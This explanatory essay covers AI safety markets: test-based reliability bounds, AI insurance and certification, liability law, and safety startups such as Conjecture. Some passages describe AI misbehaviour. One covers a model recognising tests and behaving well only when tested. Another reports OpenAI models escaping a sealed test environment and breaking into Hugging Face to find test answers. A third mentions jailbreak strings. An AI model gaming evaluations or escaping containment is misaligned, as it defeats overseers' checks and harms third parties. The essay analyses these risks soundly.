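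Hatfield-Dodds also had a commercial objection. He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but said that offering this instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues thought that guaranteed systems could plausibly compete with others. So far, the market has developed more as Hatfield-Dodds expected. Clark Barrett, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, is now joint chief executive of &Truth, and the product he described to Cade Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, is a tool for verifying software. Secure software makes it harder for an AI system or a criminal to break into things, but other methods are needed to address what the AI will choose to do within its limits.

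### Promises based on tests

A seller who can't prove that an agent makes good decisions can still measure the agent's error rate. Small error rates add up quickly over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *k* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵏ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
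| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails most tasks that take 100 steps. To complete 99% of those tasks, it has to cut its error rate per step by a factor of a hundred. A promise of repeatable tasks, such as the one the startup Conjecture made, therefore gets much harder to keep as tasks get longer.

The steps usually aren't independent, which can help or hurt. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes moves from the top row of the table to the middle one. But an agent that looks up the wrong account at step 3 may do every later step correctly but on the wrong customer's account.

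The seller can avoid this complication by testing whole tasks. If *N* trials all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, whether the trials are steps or whole tasks. So 300 clean runs of a 100-step task support a promise that fewer than 1% of such tasks fail. This takes 30,000 steps, the same number needed to show that fewer than one step in 10,000 fails, but the seller only has to assume that the tasks are independent of each other.

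Testing for common errors is fairly cheap. To promise at most one failure in 10,000 simulated refunds, a seller needs 30,000 trials without a failure, which cost $3,000 at ten cents each. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Promising at most one failure in a million takes three million clean trials and costs $300,000. A large developer could afford that, but not three million trials of a task that takes an hour and needs an expert to grade it. The seller also has to start again whenever it changes the model, because the old trials tested a different system.

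This assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the agent will handle in use. Suppose the agent has passed its 30,000 trials, and the bank then launches a new type of account. If 1% of complaints now concern that account and the agent mishandles half of them, it fails on one complaint in 200, which is fifty times the promised rate, even though the testing was done correctly and the agent hasn't changed.

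Attackers make this problem worse because they search for complaints on which the agent fails. They can send hundreds of variations, like the attackers Anthropic's data-retention rule was meant to catch, and reuse the successful wording until the bank notices. Results on ordinary complaints can't put a bound on this risk, however many there are, and simulated attacks only cover attackers about as resourceful as the testers.

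Finally, the model may be able to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, however it would behave in real use. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials are evidence of its behaviour in real use, and the bound weakens from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognises every trial, the tests provide no bound at all. The seller can't correct for this without knowing what share of the tests the model recognised. An agent that is merely unreliable has no reason to behave differently when tested, so this problem mostly concerns systems whose goals have gone wrong, which are also the systems for which a guarantee would matter most.

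The bank can reduce some of these problems by testing the agent on real complaints as they arrive, while its staff still make every decision. The sample then matches current conditions and contains fewer signs that the model could use to detect a test. This method is slow, and its results stop matching real use once the agent starts paying out money and customers learn what gets them paid. The certificates now on sale also rest on tests, so they have the same limits.

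Proof and testing are more useful together than either is alone. Suppose the tests support a promise that no more than one refund in 100 is undeserved, and the bank pays a million refunds a year. The tests don't show how large an undeserved refund could be, but the proved limit caps each one at $500. The bank can then expect to lose at most about $5 million a year to undeserved refunds, as long as the test conditions hold.

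## Can certificates, insurance and legal liability create demand for safety?

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a bank has been careful with the AI agent that handles its refunds. But an insurer can charge a careful bank less, a large customer can refuse to deal with suppliers that lack a certificate, and a court can make a careless bank pay for the harm it causes. Any of these would give a business a financial reason to buy safety, even if nobody there had an opinion about AI risk.

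### What a safer agent is worth to its owner

Suppose an AI agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing its owner a $2 million loss, so the expected annual loss is $10,000. An insurer that adds a 40% loading to cover its expenses, its profit and the cost of holding capital for a bad year would charge a premium of $14,000. If an auditor certifies a control that halves the chance of the loss, the premium falls to $7,000. The owner would therefore pay at most $7,000 a year for the control if its only benefit were the lower premium.

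The saving depends on the certificate as much as on the control. If half the applicants have the control and the insurer can't tell which ones, it has to charge everybody about $10,500. Owners with the control then overpay by $3,500, and some of them drop out, which pushes the premium towards $14,000. Installing the control in this market saves an owner nothing on insurance. This is Akerlof's used-car problem, with the insurer as the buyer.

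Insurers normally estimate probabilities from past claims, but AI agents change faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues would use tests instead. Their formula is roughly

Premium = (severity × probability × usage × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Performance tests show how often an agent fails, simulated attacks show how badly it can fail, and the model's supplier can report the customer's usage. The adjustments cover the agent's design, the industry it works in and the risk that many customers suffer the same failure at once. Adjustments of 26% and a profit margin of 10% would produce the 40% loading above.

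Actual discounts tend to be less than half the premium. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%. On a $14,000 premium, those percentages would come to at most $3,500 and about $5,600.

A certificate can be worth more for winning customers than for saving on insurance. Suppose a software company is bidding for a contract that would bring in $200,000 of profit, and a certificate raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The certificate is then worth up to $20,000 to the company, nearly three times what the agent's owner saves on insurance. Much of this advantage disappears once rivals have certificates too, although by then a company without one may be unable to bid.

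Tomei and colleagues treat insurance, auditing and purchasing standards as three of four ways in which markets can govern AI. The fourth is due diligence, the checks that investors make before they put money into a company. They value a risky investment as

*V* = *E*(*X*) − λσ(*X*)

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, σ(*X*) is its standard deviation (how widely the return might vary) and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Take an AI project with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $6 million. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values it at $7 million. If better testing cut the standard deviation to $4 million, the project would be worth $8 million to this investor, even though nobody expects it to earn any more.

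All four mechanisms depend on information, so Tomei and colleagues want developers to disclose standard facts about their systems, such as error rates and incidents. They point out that ignorance can raise or lower λ. Investors who know little may become too cautious, in which case a developer gains by disclosing more. In a boom they may become too bold, and a candid developer risks raising less money than a vague one. Anthropic's experience suggests that candour needn't deter investors. Nearly a third of its stock-market prospectus lists risks, including existential ones, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still reportedly ordered several times more shares than were on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This is reassuring for developers who want to be honest, but it also means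 that disclosing a grave risk may do little to make a company reduce it.

### What other industries show

Tomei and colleagues give one example from another industry for each mechanism, but the examples are weaker than the theory. In the example closest to the premium calculation, insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, and owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. The owners also accepted higher deductibles, which lower premiums without making buildings safer.

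The auditing example is Zoom, which hired two security firms to examine its software during the pandemic and then strengthened its encryption. Zoom was already under heavy scrutiny, so the case mainly shows how audits help a company fix problems people are complaining about. The example for purchasing standards is NASA, whose strict requirements made Apollo's suppliers more reliable. But NASA was a public agency with a huge budget and the expertise to specify what it wanted, and few buyers of refund agents are like that.

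The example for due diligence is the 2010 BP oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements. Investors then demanded fuller disclosure of BP's risks. They had the same reason to ask before the spill, and their checks evidently didn't prevent it. The spill is better evidence for liability than for due diligence, since the legal bill was much of what alarmed investors. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone would protect society, and these examples give no reason to think they would.

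Trout and colleagues give a stronger example, from anaesthesia. As malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The discounts don't explain all of this decline, but doctors learned things from the pooled claims that no single insurer could have worked out. The process began with liability, because patients could sue.

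Cyber insurance has a more worrying record and is probably the closer comparison, because attackers adapt and the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses and by 250% across the economy, though insurers may simply have turned away the most careless businesses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses two academic critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Insurers arguably also financed the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS accepts this account but blames the fact that insurers had no way to see inside their customers' security. Both explanations suggest that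 an insurance market can grow large without making its customers much safer.

### A company that sells both the certificate and the cover

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate, is trying to build the verification that cyber insurers lacked. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025).

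AIUC-1 is more specific than its rivals, according to the comparison by Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC. Under the international standard ISO 42001, companies must define how they will check their AI systems, but the standard doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards against them, and requires agents to reach set scores in tests by outside evaluators. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while ISO will probably take about five years to revise its own.

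Certification involves quarterly attack tests and annual reviews of the company's controls (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*, 2026). UiPath, which sells software that automates office work, hired the audit firm Schellman for the reviews (UiPath, *AIUC-1 certification*). The tests covered more than 2,000 scenarios, including attempts to push agents past their permitted limits (Tarre, *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents*, 2026). Intercom, a customer-service software company, describes a similar process with more than a thousand scenarios. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but a company can still change its agent the day after a test.

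CSIS reports that AIUC insures customers for up to $50 million each. The only policyholder it names is the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. That policy covers financial losses from hallucinations as well as data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a brief summary of an interview with Kvist. UiPath and Intercom have announced certificates, which don't necessarily come with insurance. No paid claim has become public, perhaps only because the market is young. Until there are claims to compare, outsiders can't tell whether certified agents cause smaller losses than uncertified ones.

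Some people who would have to buy the certificate are suspicious of it. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found startup founders divided between optimism and complaints about a "new racket". According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the insurance industry regard warnings about unpriced AI risk as a sales campaign. The critics in both groups have a point, since AIUC profits if businesses believe they need its products. But founders also have a reason to dislike a new test they might fail.

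AIUC has competitors. The reinsurer Munich Re pays out when an AI system's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. From January 2027 the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell small businesses a policy for losses caused when an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The premium for that policy would be close to a market price for the risk that an agent can't be controlled.

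### Insurers that exclude AI

Most insurance against AI losses is unintentional. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that don't mention AI. Owners of safer agents don't pay less for these policies.

Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard exclusions for general liability policies, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law, and CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover just because someone suing it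 alleged that it had used AI.

It isn't clear how many companies have lost cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, as saying that many have lost it without knowing. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, one of the insurers that filed the exclusion, has said it has no current plans to use it.

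Exclusions can increase what a business will pay for safety. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with a 0.5% chance of a $2 million loss and a control that halves this chance.

| How the owner's policy treats AI losses | What the control saves the owner per year |
|---|---|
| Covers them without pricing them | Nothing |
| Covers them, with a 25% discount for the control | $3,500 |
| Excludes them | $5,000 on average |
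| Covers them and halves the premium | $7,000 |

An uninsured owner therefore has more reason to buy the control than one whose insurer offers a typical cyber discount, provided the owner could pay the full $2 million. A company with assets of $100,000 can lose only that much, so the control is worth just $250 a year to it, and its victims would receive little of what they are owed.

In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover. But 10% of a $14,000 policy is only $1,400, and respondents did not have to commit to buying anything.

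The new policies also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could describe almost any language model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. A bank with that exclusion would have no cover for failures of the model, which is the part of its agent it is least able to inspect.

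The bank can't recover much from the developer either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and that other developers' terms are similar, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If the bank pays $200,000 a year and a defect in the model costs it $2 million, it can recover at most a tenth of its loss. The cap weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the defect, except where it fears losing customers.

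Developers have trouble insuring themselves. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle a copyright case with authors. The chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo said that cover worth billions does not exist, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

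An uninsured developer still has a reason to be careful, because it pays for its own accidents, up to the value of what it owns. But it lacks an outsider with a lot of money at stake who insists on inspecting its work.

### How the law creates buyers

A liability insurer prices only the losses that the law makes its customer pay for. Suppose the $2 million accident also costs strangers $6 million, and a new law makes the agent's owner compensate them. The owner's possible loss rises to $8 million, and the premium rises from $14,000 to $56,000. The control that halves the risk is now worth $28,000 a year to the owner instead of $7,000, so the law increases demand for the control without requiring anyone to buy it.

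The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone harmed by a defective system doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused refund. CSIS expects little change before the end of the decade, because the original 1985 directive led to few successful claims and the revision keeps many of its limits. The EU also withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

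The EU AI Act creates demand more directly, by ordering companies to take precautions and fining the worst offenders up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and its transparency rules in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were also due then, but six days before the deadline an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A startup that had planned to sell compliance tools for standalone systems in 2026 therefore lost 16 months of compulsory demand. The law can create a lot of demand, but legislators can easily postpone it.

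US states are creating demand for auditors. Illinois and New York require the most advanced AI developers to get outside audits, though neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and courts will give a successful verification some weight as evidence. CSIS favours this approach, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS report.

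A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August 2026, goes further. Courts would presume that a verified company isn't liable for the harms its verification covered, unless there was strong evidence of misconduct or concealment. This could make certificates valuable to companies even if they don't improve safety. A certificate that halved a company's chance of having to pay after an accident would save it as much as a control that halved the number of accidents, but would leave more victims to bear their own losses.

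Lawsuits can also make developers pay for harm to their users. CSIS reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, and that a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into the company in June 2026. A state can act on harms spread across many families, few of whom could afford to sue OpenAI alone. If a state sued a developer over false safety claims and won, developers would have more reason to check their safety claims before making them, and buyers would have more reason to believe those claims.

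Liability matters most for victims who have no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. CSIS reports that Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed. Hugging Face's own insurance may not help, because many cyber policies cover only attacks by a human, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. Insurers have no reason to charge OpenAI more for an insecure test environment unless a court makes it pay for break-ins like this.

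### Can buyers trust the auditors?

Companies usually pay their own auditors. An auditor that charges $20,000 a year may lose that fee if it refuses to pass a client, but if it passes a careless one, other people bear the losses. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation body.

Trout and colleagues propose involving insurers, who lose money when an auditor is too lenient. Suppose an insurer accepts a worthless certificate and charges $7,000 a year to insure an agent whose expected annual loss is still $10,000. The insurer loses $3,000 a year on average, even before its expenses, so it has good reason to choose strict auditors.

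This works in theory, but the insurer may take a long time to discover its mistake. With 50 such customers, it would expect one claim every eight years if the certified controls work and one every four years if they don't. Meanwhile, a lenient insurer can win customers by charging less, which is roughly what Schwarcz and Wolff think happened in cyber insurance. With 5,000 customers, an insurer would expect about 12 claims a year if the controls work and 25 if they don't, and would soon notice the difference. No AI insurer is likely to have that many similar customers yet, so pooling claims data could help a lot. Trout and colleagues, CSIS, and Schwarcz and Wolff all recommend collecting incident data across the industry, even though they disagree about how well insurers regulate.

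AIUC both writes the standard and sells insurance to companies that meet it. This could create a conflict of interest or remove one, depending on who pays when a certified agent fails. Established insurers back its policies, and it isn't clear how much of a loss AIUC itself would bear.

Certificates can also reward paperwork, because a company can satisfy many requirements by writing policies and keeping records, whether or not its agent improves. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking whether a car has brakes instead of measuring how quickly it stops. AIUC-1's minimum test scores are a reasonable response, because they are harder for a company with a bad agent to fake than a policy document. But the scores have all the weaknesses of promises based on tests, and a company that faces similar tests every quarter will learn to pass them.

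Liability can make the paperwork problem worse. A company that investigates an accident thoroughly may produce evidence that helps defeat it in court, so its lawyers may prefer to keep few written records. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Aviation partly solves the problem by giving pilots who report near misses anonymity and limited protection from punishment. CSIS wants the same protections for reports of AI incidents, and wants reporting of severe incidents to be compulsory.

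### Losses too large to insure

Insurance premiums don't reflect the full value of preventing a catastrophe because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. The earlier measure, which cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, is worth $100 million to society. If the developer has a $50 million policy, the measure reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $5,000. With a 40% loading, the developer's premium falls by $7,000, the same amount the bank would save by halving the risk of a $2 million accident.

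Larger policies would help, but Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above about $50 billion. An insurer can't spread a risk among customers who all suffer the loss at once, and rare events leave no claims history to base a price on.

Nuclear power is the main counterexample. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers priced nuclear accidents quite accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, partly because they employed engineers to inspect the plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the plants' operators formed a jointly owned mutual insurer and began to inspect one another. Serious incidents then declined sharply. In the US, each operator buys private insurance, the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government acts as a backstop.

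CSIS doubts that this system would transfer easily to AI. The US has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. That makes it hard to insure everyone who uses AI, but it is less of a problem for insuring developers, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. A mutual owned by those companies would give each a financial reason, which competition alone doesn't provide, to worry about its rivals' safety.

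The sums insured are still small compared with the harm. Trout and colleagues sketch a scheme in which private insurance covers the first $500 million or so and an industry pool covers losses into the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, the measure against the $1 trillion catastrophe would save each of them $400,000 a year in expected contributions, or $2 million in total. The combined saving is hundreds of times the saving on the $50 million policy and would pay for some useful research, but it is 2% of the measure's value to society.

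A government could cover losses above a private insurer's limit, but if it did so for free, developers would have no more reason to prevent the largest losses than they have now. It could charge developers more for less safe systems, though its officials would then have the same trouble measuring safety as private insurers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Developers would then need an insurer's approval to operate, so the insurer could demand precautions that they wouldn't take just to get a lower premium. But an insurer that risks only $50 million would probably still demand too few precautions.

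## How have safety-focused startups tried to fund research with products?

Certificates, insurance and lawsuits may eventually bring customers to companies that make AI safer, but startups have to pay their researchers in the meantime. Conjecture, a London startup, tried to do this by selling controllable AI, which its researchers were still trying to develop. The project wound down in 2026. Other startups have chosen narrower products and found some buyers, although investors and donors still seem to fund much of their research.

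### Conjecture's research and its first product

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 and announced it in April 2022. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the earliest large language models anyone could download. Leahy started a company partly because safety research was hard to sustain in a volunteer group, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand summary of his interviews and essays.

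The launch notice, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), names investors including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, and the founders kept most of the votes. The founders chose a for-profit company because they thought it would let them raise money quickly and leave them free to expand their alignment research.

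At first the money paid largely for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One project started from the theory that a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. If *x* is the list of neuron activities at some moment, a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder describes *x* with a longer list *f*, then rebuilds *x* from *f*. Its training minimises

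‖*x* − *Df*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

where *D* is a learned table with one direction for each entry in *f*. The first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *f*, with λ setting how much this matters, and so pushes most of them to zero. With luck, each of the few that remain corresponds to something a person can name, such as a mention of money.

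Researchers at larger companies later applied this method to much bigger models. In other early projects, Conjecture divided a network's internal states into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula, and published a widely read essay describing language models as simulators that can play many characters. No customer had asked for any of this, and Conjecture gave the results away.

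In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the critics describe themselves as a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of that community. They judged Conjecture's research poor for a company with $10 million and at least 22 staff, and thought it had grown too quickly to change direction easily. Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a hit piece but agreed that their research output had been weak. The verdict now looks a little harsh on Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, which became popular only afterwards.

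By then Conjecture had a speech-to-text product, Verbalize, which went on sale in early 2023. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They found Verbalize easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. Verbalize also already had several competitors. Transcription has nothing to do with controlling AI, so Verbalize could help safety research only by making a profit.

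That profit would have had to be large. If each of the 22 employees cost $200,000 a year, including computing power, Conjecture would have needed $4.4 million a year, and its $10 million would have lasted about 27 months. If each subscription brought in $10 a month after expenses, breaking even would have taken nearly 37,000 subscribers. The seven or so people working on products would have had to support themselves and fifteen colleagues. Conjecture's real costs may have been quite different, but a minor transcription service was unlikely to cover them.

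Conjecture had also looked for money from people who cared about the research itself. In August 2022 it discussed its strategy with FTX's charitable fund and about fifteen people who recommended grants for the fund. According to the critics, Conjecture sought a second large investment from backers sympathetic to effective altruism, and went back to ordinary venture capital when this largely failed.

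The critics thought that many of Conjecture's existing investors had little interest in alignment. One reader objected that the critics hadn't asked the investors, and said that people who had worked at Conjecture described them as fairly sympathetic. Another reader thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists want profits. Either way, the $10 million would eventually run out, and the next investor would probably want to see sales.

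### Repeating a task without fault

Conjecture's second product idea, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), was much closer to its research. The first ideas for it date from late summer 2022, and by early 2024 the whole company was working on it. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change of direction, including Lee Sharkey, lead author on the sparse autoencoder work.

In *Conjecture*, a post marking the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that CoEm "is the AI businesses actually want to buy". He argued that companies wanted a system that carried out commands exactly as instructed, not one with an unpredictable personality. He called the problem of building such a system control, and considered alignment much harder. Since nobody had solved alignment, Conjecture would work on control and sell the results.

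The plan was to break a mental task into simple steps like those a person would take, then build a component for each step using a language model or ordinary software. Leahy said that special training, artificial data and supporting software would make each component perfectly accurate. Developers could then combine the components for more complicated work.

In the bank's refund agent, for example, one component might read the customer's complaint and extract the date and amount of the disputed fee. A second looks up the account, a third checks for two identical charges, a fourth compares the amount with the $500 limit, and a fifth sends the money. Only the first needs a language model. If the bank pays the wrong amount, an employee can find the step that failed by checking what each component received and produced.

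This design also makes testing easier. If each of the five steps has to handle 20 kinds of input, testing the steps separately takes 100 tests, while testing every combination takes 3.2 million (20⁵). Testing them separately works only if each step's output depends solely on its own input. An ordinary agent can break this condition because the model reads the whole conversation at every step, so an odd phrase in the complaint may affect a decision much later.

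Leahy also made a stronger promise, writing that if a CoEm system could do a task once, it could do it any number of times without fault. For an ordinary language model, one success is little evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing its first trial, so a single success shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least 5%.

Conventional software comes closer to keeping the promise because the same program normally produces the same output from the same input. Developers can make a language model nearly as repeatable by always taking its most likely next word. But the model would also repeat its mistakes, and no two customers write the same complaint. The promise is useful to the bank only if "the same task" covers every complaint of a certain kind, including ones the system has never seen.

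Somebody then has to decide which complaints count as that kind. A component may correctly extract "$75" and "seventy-five dollars", but "the same fee as last month" contains no amount. The component could pass anything it doesn't recognise to an employee. If it handles 80% of complaints and makes almost no mistakes on them, the bank still saves a lot of work. This may well be the most realistic version of what Conjecture was offering, but it is more modest than Leahy's claim, and the component still has to recognise unfamiliar complaints reliably.

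Conjecture accepted some loss of ability in return for reliability. Leahy conceded that a CoEm system might be a worse poet than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Conjecture's *Our Story* defends this trade-off with the example of the Wright brothers, who worked on controlling a glider before they worried about a powerful engine. The language model is the engine in this analogy, and CoEm is the aeroplane. The analogy leaves out Conjecture's competitors. Developers of general-purpose models were also working on reliability, and a bank could put a gate around one of their models without buying a new kind of AI.

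CoEm also would not have dealt with every danger. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that Leahy did not expect a CoEm system to refuse harmful requests, and that he warned people could make one dangerous by removing its limits or running it in an open-ended loop. It also reports that the company's December 2024 roadmap treated formal guarantees as a speculative long-term possibility. So in 2024 Conjecture could sell only a method of building software that it hoped would be more reliable, and customers would have had to test whether it was.

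The tool for this method was Tactics. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertises it as "Programming for the AI Era", with automations that customers can rely on and steps they can review. Conjecture also invites partners to commission "bespoke solutions" or use its models in their own software. Bespoke work is a sensible way to learn what customers need, but it is hard to fund research with. A company that builds a refund system for one bank has to redo much of the work for an insurer, so its costs rise almost as quickly as its sales unless it can reuse many of the components.

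Secrecy probably made the product harder to sell. Conjecture had a strict policy on dangerous information, because a method for building more capable AI could do harm if it spread. Employees might not know about each other's projects, and only Leahy had access to all of them. The critics complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate CoEm as a result. A buyer who can't check a reliability claim against independent results faces Akerlof's problem and will pay less for the product. Conjecture could have let serious customers run private tests, but that helps only with customers who are already interested.

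### How Conjecture ended

It isn't clear that CoEm ever brought in much money. In February 2024 Leahy mentioned a first group of enterprise customers and said that Conjecture was looking for a few more. The company had about 20 staff at the time. No customer names, contract values or revenue figures appear to be public. Conjecture's website was still inviting partners for Tactics in August 2025, but this is only weak evidence of poor sales, since growing companies also look for partners.

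Conjecture changed its product plans in 2025. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* describes this as an example of how commercial competition and a lack of funding can redirect a safety research agenda, but doesn't identify the new product. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. It is not publicly known whether the legal company still exists or whether anyone took over Tactics.

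Nobody outside the company can say with confidence why Conjecture's plan fell short. Conjecture may never have made the components accurate enough. It may have succeeded only on tasks that were too simple or too varied to make a good business. Or customers may have liked the product but still preferred a general-purpose model that was improving every few months. Failed trials would suggest the first explanation, successful trials that led to few sales the second, and customers leaving for a competitor the third. Conjecture doesn't seem to have published figures on any of these.

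Competition is a plausible explanation, because the critics had described the problem in 2023. If Conjecture found a good product, a competitor could copy it and build it on a better model. Conjecture would then have to spend heavily on training its own advanced models or buy access to somebody else's, partly funding the companies it was worried about with its customers' money. Ordinary agents were also becoming more reliable, as the tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed, so a specialist had to improve each year just to keep its advantage.

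Conjecture's failure is poor evidence that businesses won't pay for controllability. Businesses already buy gates, access limits and monitors that work with whatever model they choose. Conjecture asked them to adopt a new way of building AI from a small company with little money. Many customers might refuse that even if they wanted what CoEm promised.

### Narrower products

The closest parallel to CoEm is Elicit, a research assistant that grew out of Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought used donations to study whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into pieces small enough to check. In one experiment, programmers took turns working on a puzzle for ten minutes each, and had to rely on what earlier participants had left. Ought then applied similar ideas to language models and built Elicit, which finds scientific papers, extracts information from them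 and summarises the results. Users can check an answer against the passage it came from.

Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation in September 2023, with $9 million from investors. Elicit raised another $22 million in February 2025. It sells subscriptions to individual researchers and research organisations. Elicit says these were bringing in more than $1 million a year within months of going on sale. At the $200,000 per employee assumed for Conjecture, $1 million would pay for five people.

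Elicit and Conjecture's CoEm both divided mental work into steps that a person could inspect, but CoEm required more of its customers. A scientist who tries Elicit already reviews papers by hand and can see within an afternoon whether it saves time. It can make mistakes, as long as they are easy to spot. Conjecture's customers had to bring their own tasks, wait for somebody to build a system and then trust it to work unattended. This may explain a good deal of the difference in how the two companies fared, although they also differed in many other ways.

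Startups can also sell safety research directly to customers who want it. Carnegie Mellon University researchers Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou founded Gray Swan in 2024. They had already helped show that an automatically generated string of apparent gibberish would get chatbots from several companies to answer forbidden requests. Gray Swan sells attack testing and a filter that blocks attacks, and it runs public contests with prizes for making AI systems misbehave.

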